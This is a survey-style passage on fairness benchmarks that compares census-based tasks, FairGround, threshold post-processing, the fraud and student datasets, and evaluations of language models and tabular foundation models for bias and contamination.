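Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome and four other prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million US households a year. Each task has 255 versions, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. The table describes the national data for 2018. Its last two columns give the accuracy of predicting the same label for everyone and the accuracy of gradient boosting.

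| Task | What the model predicts | People included | Rows | Same label | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, working, income of at least $100 | 1,599,229 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,127,446 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
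| ACSEmployment | Being employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 2,320,013 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute of over 20 minutes | Over 16, employed | 1,428,642 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The tasks differ in how much accuracy an intervention can lose. On ACSMobility, gradient boosting is only 2.1 points more accurate than giving everyone the same label, which would eliminate any gap between groups. If a paper reports that a fairness method lowers accuracy by "only two points" on this task, the resulting model is barely more accurate than giving everyone the same label.

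### Results across states and years

Ding and colleagues trained a gradient boosted model on ACSIncome in each state and then tried to give white and Black people equal rates of positive predictions. They used the same three interventions as in their experiment with Adult's income cut-off: fair representations, the reductions approach and group-specific thresholds.

Fair representations reduced the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A researcher with data from a single state could therefore have concluded that parity lowers accuracy very little or that it lowers it considerably, depending on the state.

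Ding and colleagues trained models on data from California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each one in the other 49 states. Accuracy and the gap between white and Black people could each go up or down unpredictably. Models that satisfied demographic parity in the state where they were trained could violate it in others, probably because the thresholds that achieve parity depend on how scores are distributed within each group. If cut-offs of 0.5 for white people and 0.4 for Black people select 35% of both groups in one state, the same cut-offs need not select equal shares in a state with different jobs and wages.

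Fairness was more stable over time. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but their demographic parity gaps hardly changed, with or without a fairness intervention. Because this covers only four years, it is only weak evidence that fairness results on data from 1994 or the 1970s still hold.

Researchers also have to decide whether to apply an intervention to the whole country or to each state separately. The table shows both options for ACSIncome. The gap in the table is the positive prediction rate for white people minus the rate for Black people.

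| | Accuracy, national | Gap, national | Accuracy, state by state | Gap, state by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Group-specific thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Working state by state improved accuracy by about a point for both interventions but did not change their order. Thresholds removed nearly the whole gap, while fair representations left most of the gap in place and reduced accuracy more. The ranking of two methods can therefore stay the same even when the size of an effect varies a great deal, at least when one method is much better than the other.

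Ding and colleagues also compared ACSIncome with their reconstruction of Adult to see whether newer and larger data would reduce disparities.

| | Reconstructed Adult, 1994 | ACSIncome, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The gap was larger on ACSIncome, but this is not good evidence that it grew. Adult has few high-earning Black people. If the test set held 30% of the rows, it would include about 160 of them, and the 11.5-point gap would have a margin of error of about eight points. An income of $50,000 was also much less unusual in 2018. The comparison does support the weaker conclusion that 32 times as many rows did not remove the gap.

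More data has helped in other fields. After researchers found that commercial face recognition performed badly on darker-skinned women, IBM retrained its system on more diverse images and reported a tenfold fall in errors for this group. Ding and colleagues argue that image models can, in principle, approach zero errors for everyone. But two people with the same age, job and education may earn different amounts, so an income model will always make some wrong predictions, and a larger dataset does not determine who gets them.

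### FairGround's 5,440 models

Simson and colleagues used their FairGround collection to compare seven interventions on 44 datasets, far more than earlier studies used. The datasets gave 136 scenarios, each a dataset paired with a choice of protected attribute, so Adult by sex and Adult by race count as two. In each scenario, they ran the seven interventions and an ordinary logistic regression on five random splits, which produced 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models.

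The interventions included fair representations, adversarial debiasing, a version of the reductions approach that searches a fixed grid of weights on the fairness constraints, and a post-processing method. Simson and colleagues measured how much each one changed accuracy and fairness compared with the logistic regression. Their formula for the equalized odds gap includes only true positive rates, so it computes the equal opportunity gap.

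Many of the changes were at most 0.01 in either direction. Fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably and none consistently ranked first. Fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial debiasing often greatly reduced accuracy while improving fairness.

The study also tests how far results on the most popular datasets extend to others. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven methods never had the smallest gap on either fairness metric, but each had the smallest equalized odds gap at least once across all 44 datasets. A researcher who used only the popular datasets could have wrongly dismissed these methods as always inferior. However, some of these additional results were probably due to luck, because there were so many scenarios and so many of the differences were tiny.

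Many of the collection's 44 entries are also versions of one another. It includes four versions of German Credit, four of Bank Marketing, three of COMPAS and two of each census task. If all versions of a dataset count as one entry, and all the census tasks count as one, 22 remain. Other large comparisons are even less varied. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) evaluated eight methods on 44 tasks, all drawn from five datasets.

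Simson and colleagues trained random forests to predict each intervention's results from the properties of the datasets. Other properties mattered besides proxies for the protected attribute. The difference in base rates was critical for some methods and negligible for others. For adversarial debiasing, the share of columns with yes-or-no values or whole numbers mattered more than how easily the model could infer the protected attribute.

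These findings could help researchers choose suitable test data, but they do not establish causes. The share of yes-or-no columns may itself matter, or it may only help the forest identify which family a dataset belongs to. A forest trained on three versions of German Credit will easily predict the fourth.

### The evidence for adjusting thresholds

In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, the best way to equalise error rates was to train the most accurate model available without regard to fairness, then set a separate cut-off for each group. No other method they tested did better at any level of fairness.

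"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" argues that earlier papers often made post-processing look worse than it is, for two reasons. Researchers usually used post-processing to make error rates exactly equal across groups, but allowed the competing method to leave a small gap, which is easier to achieve. The competing method also often used a better underlying model.

| | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
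|---|---|---|
| A, no adjustment | 82% | 20 points |
| A, cut-offs set for no gap | 77% | 0 points |
| B, as its developers report it | 79% | 6 points |
| B, cut-offs set for accuracy alone | 81% | 19 points |
| A, cut-offs set for a gap of 6 points | 80% | 6 points |

B still has a gap of six points, and A is more accurate than B when it is allowed the same gap. A paper might instead compare B's 79% with the adjusted A's 77% and report an improvement of two points.

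Cruz and Hardt call the step in the fourth row unprocessing. It means taking a model trained to be fair and choosing new cut-offs for each group to make it as accurate as possible, with no fairness constraint. If B had reached 84% after unprocessing, its scores would have been better than A's, and the researcher should have applied the group-specific cut-offs to B's scores instead of A's.

Formally, both steps choose a cut-off for each group to minimise errors, subject to

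|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = y)| ≤ r

for every pair of groups a and b, and for y = 0 and y = 1. Setting r = 0 gives exact equalized odds. Setting r so high that the constraint has no effect gives unprocessing. Most software offers only r = 0, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best cut-offs for any value of r. Allowing a small gap can avoid an unattractive feature of exact equality, which often requires the system to randomise some people's predictions.

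Unprocessing should hardly change an ordinary model, because a well-calibrated score already has the same best cut-off for every group. Consider someone with a score of t. A positive prediction is wrong with probability 1 − t, and a negative one with probability t. If a false positive costs c₁ and a false negative costs c₂, the expected costs are equal when (1 − t)·c₁ = t·c₂, so the best cut-off is

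t = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

This does not depend on the group. With equal costs it is 0.5 for everyone.

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They trained 50 versions of each with different settings, for 1,000 models per experiment. They ran the experiment on each of the five census tasks with four racial groups, on the same tasks with only white and Black people, and on the medical survey, for a total of 11,000 models. In each experiment, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate, and adjusted its cut-offs to reach every level of fairness.

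This one model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error, in all 11 experiments. It always used gradient boosting. With four racial groups, it came from ordinary training on ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, and from a fairness method on the other three census tasks. Those fairness methods apparently helped by producing better scores, and the rest of the result came from the cut-offs.

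Earlier work had predicted this result. In the paper that introduced threshold adjustment, Hardt and colleagues proved that applying it to a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal result. Ding and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that no method would beat it on their census tasks, because a well-tuned collection of decision trees probably comes close to the lowest possible error. Hardt co-wrote the papers presenting the original method, the conjecture and the test, but the code and detailed results are public.

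Other researchers have constructed examples where post-processing is not the best choice, although no such case appeared among Cruz and Hardt's 11,000 models. All their data came from US surveys. The medical survey was by far the smallest dataset and gave the least certain results, and Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that scores may be further from optimal on small datasets. They left out German Credit because of its size, age and faulty sex codes, so their finding may not hold for its 1,000 loans. The finding also doesn't help anyone who does not know each person's group when making the prediction.

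### Why the two findings may be compatible

The two studies were designed to answer different questions, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. In FairGround, no method consistently performs best, and the post-processing method never does on the three most popular datasets. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, no other method outperforms post-processing.

FairGround ranks methods on one metric at a time, so a method that gives everyone the same prediction would come first on fairness and last on accuracy. Cruz and Hardt instead compare accuracy among models with the same remaining fairness gap, so such a method gains no advantage from its perfect fairness.

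The underlying models also differ, since Simson and colleagues applied post-processing to logistic regression, while the in-processing methods trained their own models. Logistic regression is 2.6 points less accurate than gradient boosting on ACSIncome, and none of Cruz and Hardt's models based on it came near the best results on that task. In theory, post-processing is guaranteed to give good results only when the scores it adjusts are nearly optimal, so the theory does not imply that adjusting a weaker model will outperform other methods.

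The two studies may also have tested different post-processing methods. Simson and colleagues describe theirs as the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, but in one table they label it calibrated equalized odds, a different technique. FairGround also includes datasets with as few as 118 rows, where chance has more influence and models are less likely to be close to optimal.

If most comparisons mix up the effect of the fairness method with the quality of the underlying model, we would expect unstable rankings. Applying unprocessing to all the FairGround datasets would show how much of the instability remains. Until then, the evidence favours adjusted thresholds on large tables and is inconclusive on small ones. A reported improvement over post-processing on Adult is convincing only if both methods use equally good models and leave the same gap between groups.

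### Post-processing in eight evaluations

Thresholds may not help every model, even if they are the best available method. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's version of the method to models for criminal justice, income, law school, consumer credit, farm loans, health care and education. The eight evaluations use seven data sources, because two use the same law school data.

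Narla measured the demographic parity gap before and after adjusting each model to remove it. The gap shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but grew in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. The table shows some of the results, including two failures that disappeared when Narla changed the procedure.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after | Gap after changing the procedure |
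|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 0.351 | 0.030 | |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 | 0.373 | 0.078, counting only groups of at least 30 people |
| School maths results, random forest | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.007, with cut-offs chosen on separate data |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.009 | 0.031 | |

The failure on census income came from very small groups. Narla compared the highest and lowest rates among all racial categories, and the test set of 20,000 people had only five in one category and 25 in another. Without such groups, the adjustment reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

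The remaining failure occurred because Narla had chosen the cut-offs using the data that trained the models. A random forest memorises most of its training data, so its scores on that data are unrealistically good, and cut-offs based on them work badly for new people. Choosing the cut-offs on separate data solved the problem. The exact figures deserve little weight, because a fifth of the 395 pupils is only about 80 people, and a gap between 40 girls and 40 boys has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points.

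The evidence that thresholds harm models that are already close to parity is weaker. It consists of four cases from two lending datasets, and in one of them the gap grew by only 0.001. The farm loan result also has another explanation. The model predicted default for about 2% of each type of business before the adjustment and 16% to 19% afterwards. When a model flags very few borrowers, the difference between groups has to be small, and flagging eight times as many allows a larger one. The ratio between the rates for partnerships and corporations moved closer to 1, from 0.65 to 1.04.

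The same thing happened with loans from LendingClub. Narla found that an ordinary model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest quarter. The adjustment brought this ratio to 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4% overall. Only 20% of the loans had ended in default. Poorer borrowers were far more likely to be predicted to default than before, even though the ratio makes the adjustment look successful.

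Narla points out that the constraint is not the only cause, because the software also chose cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy. This measure gives defaulters as a group the same weight as the much larger group of reliable borrowers, which alone would make a model flag more people. The study did not include an ordinary model with cut-offs chosen for balanced accuracy, which would have separated the two effects.

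The Taiwan data also fit the pattern. When Narla imposed equalized odds on three models trained on this data, all three gaps grew from starting values between 0.011 and 0.018. Adult has a large gap between the sexes, so results on Adult probably make an intervention look better than it would be for a model with a small gap.

### Newer data with the same kind of label

The census tasks are newer and larger than Adult, and much better documented. But ACSIncome keeps Adult's contrived label, whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the other four labels are no closer to hiring or lending decisions. For example, an employer may care about the length of an applicant's commute but has no need to predict it from census data.

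Some of the tasks also have little unfairness to remove. When Cruz and Hardt included only white and Black people, the most accurate model had an equalized odds gap below 0.1 on every task except ACSIncome, and below 0.01 on ACSMobility and ACSEmployment. They advise against using those two tasks with only two groups. With four racial groups, the gap on ACSIncome rose from 0.16 to 0.38, making it a much harder test.

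### A label tied to a bank's decision

The Bank Account Fraud datasets address the problem of the label. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) derived them from real online applications to open an account at a large bank. The label records whether an application was fraudulent. A bank rejects applicants it predicts are fraudulent, so a false positive means that an honest person cannot open an account.

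To protect applicants' privacy, Jesus and colleagues added noise to the records, trained a generative model on them, and published only artificial applications, in six versions of a million rows each. The first version resembles the bank's data, and in the other five they changed the relationship between age and fraud.

| Version | Share over 50 | Fraud rate, 50 or under | Fraud rate, over 50 | Other change |
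|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | None |
| I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | None |
| II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | None |
| III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud is easier to detect in the younger group |
| IV | 50% | 0.3%, later 1.5% | 1.7%, later 1.5% | Fraud rates change after six months |
| V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As in III, but only for the first six months |

Researchers train on the first six months and test on the last two, as a bank would have to do. Jesus and colleagues tried 100 settings of a gradient boosting algorithm on every version. On the base version, the most accurate models flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger honest applicants. The models that did best on the base version did not always do best on the others, especially when the pattern of fraud changed over time. This shows that rankings of ordinary models can change between versions,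 but the experiment included no fairness interventions, so it does not show whether their rankings change too.

These datasets also reduce the problem of selective labels, because the bank screened out few applicants before recording the outcome, mostly for legal reasons or because they were under 18 or lived abroad. But the data have no column for sex or race, so the only protected attributes available are age, income and employment status. The classes are also far more imbalanced than in Adult or the Taiwan data, with about one fraudulent application in 100. And because the label records fraud, results cannot show how fairly a model would predict whether honest customers repay their debts.

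### Data from outside the United States

Most of the alternatives are American. Nearly 60% of FairGround's datasets come from the United States, and none comes specifically from an African country. Legast and colleagues looked for a European replacement in a search engine that lists more than 200 fairness datasets. They wanted an openly available table that was no more than 25 years old, described people in Europe, and had a label that was clearly good or bad for the person. Only Student Performance qualified. It records the grades of pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools, and the larger of its two files has 649 rows.

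One in-processing method produced different patterns on Adult, COMPAS and Student Performance as its setting moved from no fairness constraint to perfect demographic parity. On Adult, stronger constraints generally reduced the gaps between groups. On COMPAS, the gaps first grew and then shrank, and accuracy fell sharply when they shrank. On Student Performance, the model had almost no demographic parity gap between girls and boys without the constraint, and adding the constraint never made the gap smaller.

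In Student Performance, the gap is larger by age than by sex, but age is a questionable protected attribute there. Pupils aged 18 or over have often repeated a year, and it is reasonable to use past failure to predict exam results. The dataset avoids Adult's American focus, but it is too small and has too little disparity between the sexes to replace Adult.

### Simulated data with known bias

Simulated data can include the true outcomes behind biased labels, which none of these replacements do. In *Where to Intervene*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) used a generator called BiasOnDemand alongside Adult, COMPAS and the Utah part of ACSIncome. They created 30,000 artificial people and tested six combinations of three faults: unequal group sizes, historical bias and measurement error.

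Angelozzi and Arcolezi's results give some support to Cruz and Hardt. Post-processing methods tended to offer the most stable balance between fairness and accuracy. Reweighing also reduced the gaps reliably, but it often lowered accuracy noticeably, whereas in Asiaee and Aryan's experiment on Adult it barely affected accuracy. However, the setting was unusual because Angelozzi and Arcolezi studied models trained on artificial copies of data with strong privacy protection, and the noise that protects privacy can itself increase disparities.

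Angelozzi and Arcolezi also adjusted their simulation until the fairness metrics showed strong bias, so the interventions always had bias to correct. Their results cannot show how often real data are this biased, or whether an intervention would help when the bias is mild.

### Choosing a varied collection

Simson and colleagues propose replacing Adult with a collection of datasets. To choose the collection, they compare the effects of the seven interventions across scenarios. They start with the scenario whose results agree least with all the others, then repeatedly add the one that agrees least with those already chosen. They use each dataset only once and stop when no remaining scenario has a negative average correlation with the collection.

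The full collection has 22 scenarios, and a smaller one has five: two census tasks, heart disease diagnoses, mortgage applications and police stops in New York. Neither includes Adult or the Taiwan data. The full collection includes three versions of German Credit. The procedure selects for disagreement between results, and some of the disagreement on German Credit is bound to be noise because the dataset has only 1,000 rows.

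## Testing language models and tabular foundation models on these datasets

Most of the models described so far learned only from the dataset used to test them. Researchers now also use the standard datasets to test models that have already learned from other data, including large language models, which predict text, and tabular foundation models, which predict labels in tables they were not trained on.

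### Turning a row into a prompt

A language model takes text as its input, so researchers write out each row as a list of column names and values. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, kept ten of Adult's columns. In their format, the record of the 90-year-old widow looks like this:

> workclass: ?; hours per week: 40; sex: Female; age: 90; occupation: ?; capital loss: 4356; education: HS-grad; capital gain: 0; marital status: Widowed; relationship: Not-in-family

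The researchers instruct the model to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, list the two permitted answers, and then give it the person's row. They treat each answer as a prediction and calculate the fairness gaps as they would for any classifier.

A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the row, while a few-shot prompt adds some labelled rows as examples. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled rows.

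Wrong descriptions do more harm with language models than with ordinary classifiers, because a language model's predictions depend on the words. One of Liu and colleagues' sample prompts for German Credit describes a man who owns his home and wants a radio or television. According to Grömping's correction, the codes behind this description probably mean a tenant who wants furniture or equipment, and the recorded sex is also unreliable. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, labelled almost every customer a good risk. Liu and colleagues suggest that the dataset's vague features may be the reason, but false descriptions may also have contributed.

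### Early results on Adult

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used test sets of 200 people from Adult. In one version, men and women had equal base rates, so a perfect model would have had no demographic parity gap between them. Zero-shot, the gap was 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for GPT-4. With 100 people of each sex, the margin of error could be as large as 0.14, so the test cannot show which model was fairer.

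In two other versions, the men's base rate was 50 and 100 percentage points higher than the women's, and GPT-3.5's gap grew to 0.31 and 0.46. A perfectly accurate model would have had gaps of 0.50 and 1.00, but *DecodingTrust* presents the growth in GPT-3.5's gap as a fairness problem.

The examples in a prompt also affected the results. On the test set with equal base rates, GPT-4's gap was 0.10 when the prompt contained 32 examples with equal base rates, and 0.28 when every man in the examples had a high income and every woman a low one.

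*DecodingTrust* also reports that 16 balanced examples reduced GPT-3.5's gap from 0.46 to 0.25 on a test set with a base rate gap of 50 points. But elsewhere it gives 0.46 as the zero-shot result for a base rate gap of 100 points. The zero-shot result for a gap of 50 points is apparently 0.31, which would make the reduction 6 points instead of 21.

Liu and colleagues found larger gaps for GPT-3.5. Its zero-shot equal opportunity gap between men and women was 48 points, which fell to 27 when they left sex out of the prompt. Besse and colleagues had seen almost no change when they trained ordinary classifiers without the sex column, so the word "Female" itself seems to have affected GPT-3.5's predictions. The remaining 27 points are harder to interpret because the prompt still included the relationship column, which has values such as "Husband" and "Wife".

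Fine-tuning on Adult's training rows reduced the gap to 7 points, compared with 12 for a small neural network. Including 50 examples with deliberately reversed labels reduced the gap to 4 points but made the predictions much less accurate.

### Asking for a probability

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced folktexts, software that turns ACSIncome and the other census tasks into prompts. Each prompt contains a statement that the person took part in a 2018 US survey, some facts about them, and a question about whether their income was (A) below or (B) above $50,000.

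Before a language model writes anything, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. Folktexts reads the probabilities of the two letters and converts them into a score:

score = P("B") / (P("A") + P("B"))

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.45 and "B" a probability of 0.30, the score is 0.40. Models often favour one letter or position, so the software also swaps the answers and averages the two scores. A researcher can instead ask the model to state the probability as a number.

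Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models zero-shot on 160,000 people from ACSIncome. The table compares two of them with ordinary models trained on 1.5 million rows. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner.

| Model | Form of answer | AUC | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Letter | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
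| GPT-4o mini | Number | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Letter | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Number | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression | Score | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Gradient boosting | Score | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Both language models, given no labelled rows, ranked people better than logistic regression did. But their scores were badly calibrated, so a cut-off of 0.5 often misclassified people. This can distort fairness gaps as well as accuracy. Two small models from Google's Gemma family predicted a high income for almost everyone, which makes the demographic parity gap close to zero.

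Calibration also differed by race in some models. In the two worst cases, Black people scored 0.17 and 0.13 lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. The differences were smaller in the other models, some of which favoured Black people.

### Language models against older methods

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison between language models and older fairness methods, using six tasks: Adult and COMPAS, each by sex and by race, and the Taiwan data by sex and by age. Their main language model was GPT-4o mini. They tested it with eight interventions that change the 16 examples in the prompt, for instance by balancing the groups or searching for a set that gives fair results.

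They also tested four stronger models on Adult, including GPT-5. Newer models have since surpassed all four. The table shows some of the Adult results by sex.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label for everyone | 0.752 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary classifiers, no intervention | 0.849 | 0.181 | 0.096 |
| Ordinary classifiers, average of eight interventions | 0.834 | 0.108 | 0.093 |
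| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 0.768 | 0.262 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o mini, average of eight interventions | 0.785 | 0.154 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.833 | 0.262 | 0.316 |
| GPT-5, average of eight interventions | 0.750 | 0.207 | 0.161 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned without intervention | 0.871 | 0.168 | 0.055 |

GPT-5 came close to the ordinary classifiers without any labelled rows, but with the interventions it was on average no more accurate than labelling everyone a low earner. The results on the Taiwan data by sex were worse. GPT-4o mini's zero-shot accuracy was 77.9%, the same as predicting that everyone will pay, and the interventions lowered it to 66.9% on average.

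Papers on language models and tables often leave out this baseline. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) surveyed five such papers and found that none reported it. It also re-tested Tabula-8B, a language model fine-tuned on about four million tables. On 64 datasets with two possible labels, the model's median advantage over the baseline was only 2.5 percentage points.

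Li and colleagues report that demographic parity gaps across the six tasks were 48% smaller with the older methods. Without COMPAS by race, the difference is 31%.

Fine-tuning made language models much more competitive. Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini reached 87.1% accuracy on Adult, about the same as gradient boosting, which Li and colleagues did not include in their study. But their fine-tuned models with interventions were not significantly fairer than the older methods in any of 18 comparisons. Each fine-tuning run took about an hour and cost about $8.

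Earlier papers reported more favourable results for language models, but Li and colleagues point out that those papers used test sets with equal numbers of people for each combination of group and label. They repeated their tests on 512 people from Adult, chosen either this way or at random. The average demographic parity gap between the sexes was 0.074 on the balanced sets and 0.162 on the random ones. Much of this difference is unavoidable, because balancing gives both sexes the same base rate. The equal opportunity gap was almost the same on both.

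The equal opportunity gap by race rose from 0.090 to 0.172 on the random sets, but this may be mostly noise. A random sample of 512 people includes only about 11 non-white high earners. If a model correctly identified 60% of the high earners in both groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.12 in the random sample and 0.05 in the balanced one.

### Whether the models have already seen the answers

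Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the data that researchers later use to test it. This is a serious risk with Adult, which has been online since 1996 and exists in many copies. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, developed four tests of whether a model can reproduce a table word for word:

- **Header test:** continue the file from its first few rows.
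- **Row completion:** continue the file from a random position.
- **Feature completion:** fill in a highly distinctive value missing from a random row.
- **First token:** give just the beginning of the next row.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce the first rows of Adult, which often appear in online tutorials and notebooks. The other three tests gave no evidence that the models had memorized the rest, but a model may store rows that a prompt fails to extract.

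To test whether memorization affected accuracy, Bordt and colleagues altered the data so that a model would be less likely to recognise it. They compared Adult with an income task from the 2022 American Community Survey, which was not online before 2022. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with 20 examples in the prompt.

| Version of the data | Adult | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 78% |
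| A few digits changed | 81% | 78% |
| Columns renamed and numbers rounded | 79% | 77% |
| Column names and categories replaced with codes, numbers rescaled | 63% | 57% |

Renaming and rounding lowered accuracy by two points on Adult and one on the newer data, which is little evidence that memorized rows helped. Bordt and colleagues report an average drop of six points on memorized datasets, but half of it comes from the Titanic passenger list, where GPT-4 fell from 96% to 80%. The much larger drop in the last row of the table shows that the model relied heavily on the meaning of words such as "education".

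Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, argue that Bordt and colleagues' tests miss weaker forms of contamination. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions about eight datasets, including Adult and the Taiwan data. Some questions hid a fifth of a row's values and offered five ways to fill them in. Others asked the model to pick the one real row out of five. The results indicated contamination in four of the eight datasets. When the researchers ran Bordt and colleagues' tests on Adult, six models reproduced no rows in 250 attempts. The researchers say their own results contradict this apparent lack of memorization.

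Silvestri and colleagues set a low threshold for contamination, however. They count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing, and general knowledge can be enough for that. For example, a model that has never seen Adult could still reject an option that lists a husband as female. They treat also beating guesses based on the column frequencies as stronger evidence.

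Memorization would raise accuracy, but it could move a fairness gap in either direction. If a model remembers the labels of a share m of a group's high earners and predicts the rest as usual, the group's true positive rate becomes

m + (1 − m) · TPR

Suppose the rate on rows the model has not memorized is 60% for men and 45% for women, a gap of 15 points. If the model has memorized 40% of the rows in each group, the rates rise to 76% and 67%, and the gap shrinks to 9 points. If it has memorized 40% of the men's rows but only 20% of the women's, the women's rate is 56% and the gap grows to 20 points.

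Li and colleagues argue that contamination would favour the language models in their study, which still performed worse. This is a good defence of their conclusion about accuracy, but not of the one about fairness.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models read tables directly, without converting rows to text. A user gives the model a table in which only some rows are labelled, and the model predicts the missing labels without retraining. Some of these models, such as TabPFN, learn to do this from huge numbers of artificial tables.

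Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built fairness into this first stage of training. Their model, FairTFM, learned from 300,000 artificial tables. In each one, the training program picked a random column to serve as the protected attribute and removed it from the ordinary features. One part of the model then predicted the label y and another predicted the protected attribute s, with a combined error of

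L = error(y) + λ · error(s)

Both parts use a shared internal description of each person. Training improves the second part's predictions of s, but it also adjusts the shared description to make s harder to predict. A higher λ puts more weight on hiding s. A bank could then mark sex as the protected attribute in its labelled rows, and would not need to give the model the sex of the people whose labels it predicts.

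Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, one for each combination of five labels, three protected attributes and eight states. They also tested it on 12 tasks from other sources.

| Model | Accuracy, 120 tasks | Demographic parity gap, 120 tasks | Accuracy, 12 tasks | Demographic parity gap, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.793 | 0.097 |
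| Gradient boosting | 0.744 | 0.116 | 0.780 | 0.100 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.077 | 0.752 | 0.049 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.059 | 0.708 | 0.011 |

On the 120 tasks, FairTFM reduced the gap by about a third to a half compared with TabPFN, but its accuracy was 4 to 8 percentage points lower. Kenfack and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as 2–11% relative to the strongest tabular foundation model, but by their own figures it is 5–11%, and the 2% is relative to gradient boosting.

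The loss of accuracy looks larger when compared with the simplest baseline, which predicts the same outcome for everyone. Nationally, this baseline is about 64% accurate on average across the five labels. If its accuracy is similar in the eight states, TabPFN beats it by about 13 points, and FairTFM with λ = 25 loses more than half of that advantage.

Three of the 12 additional tasks use Adult, so they are not independent of census data. Two use German Credit, one of them with the column from which sex cannot be recovered. Two predict whether celebrities in photographs are blond or smiling, and the others concern reoffending, hospital readmission and bar exams. This leaves German Credit by age as the only usable lending task.

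The gap of 0.011 on these tasks also needs checking. Kenfack and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.10 for it, which is impossibly large for non-negative gaps with such a small average across 12 tasks with three runs each. Either the standard deviation is wrong or the average includes positive and negative gaps that cancel out.

The comparison between FairTFM and the reductions approach on the 12 tasks also has a problem. With a tolerance of 0.90, the reductions approach should have almost no effect, so the gap should stay near gradient boosting's 0.100, but it was 0.066, about the same as with a tolerance of 0.01. The software may not have applied the constraint as intended, which makes it hard to tell whether FairTFM is better.

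FairTFM was trained only on artificial tables, so it cannot have memorized rows from Adult. But it still learns each task from the labelled rows it receives, so it does not correct biased or missing labels.

### When the input is a CV or a conversation

Cruz and colleagues give the example of someone who shows a language model a CV and asks how likely the applicant is to perform well. The tests on Adult instead state the person's sex explicitly and ask for a guess about income in an old survey. A model might correctly guess that a woman earned less than $50,000 in 1993 and still recommend her for a job. Another might show no gap between men and women on Adult but favour CVs with men's names.

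Tests based on decisions can even show a gap in the opposite direction. Cruz and colleagues describe a study in which Tamkin and colleagues invented people facing various decisions and changed only their demographic details. The model was more likely to approve a small business loan for members of minorities and less likely to approve one for older people. A gap on Adult is therefore a good reason to test a chatbot on the prompts an employer or lender would use, but it may not predict the size or direction of the result.

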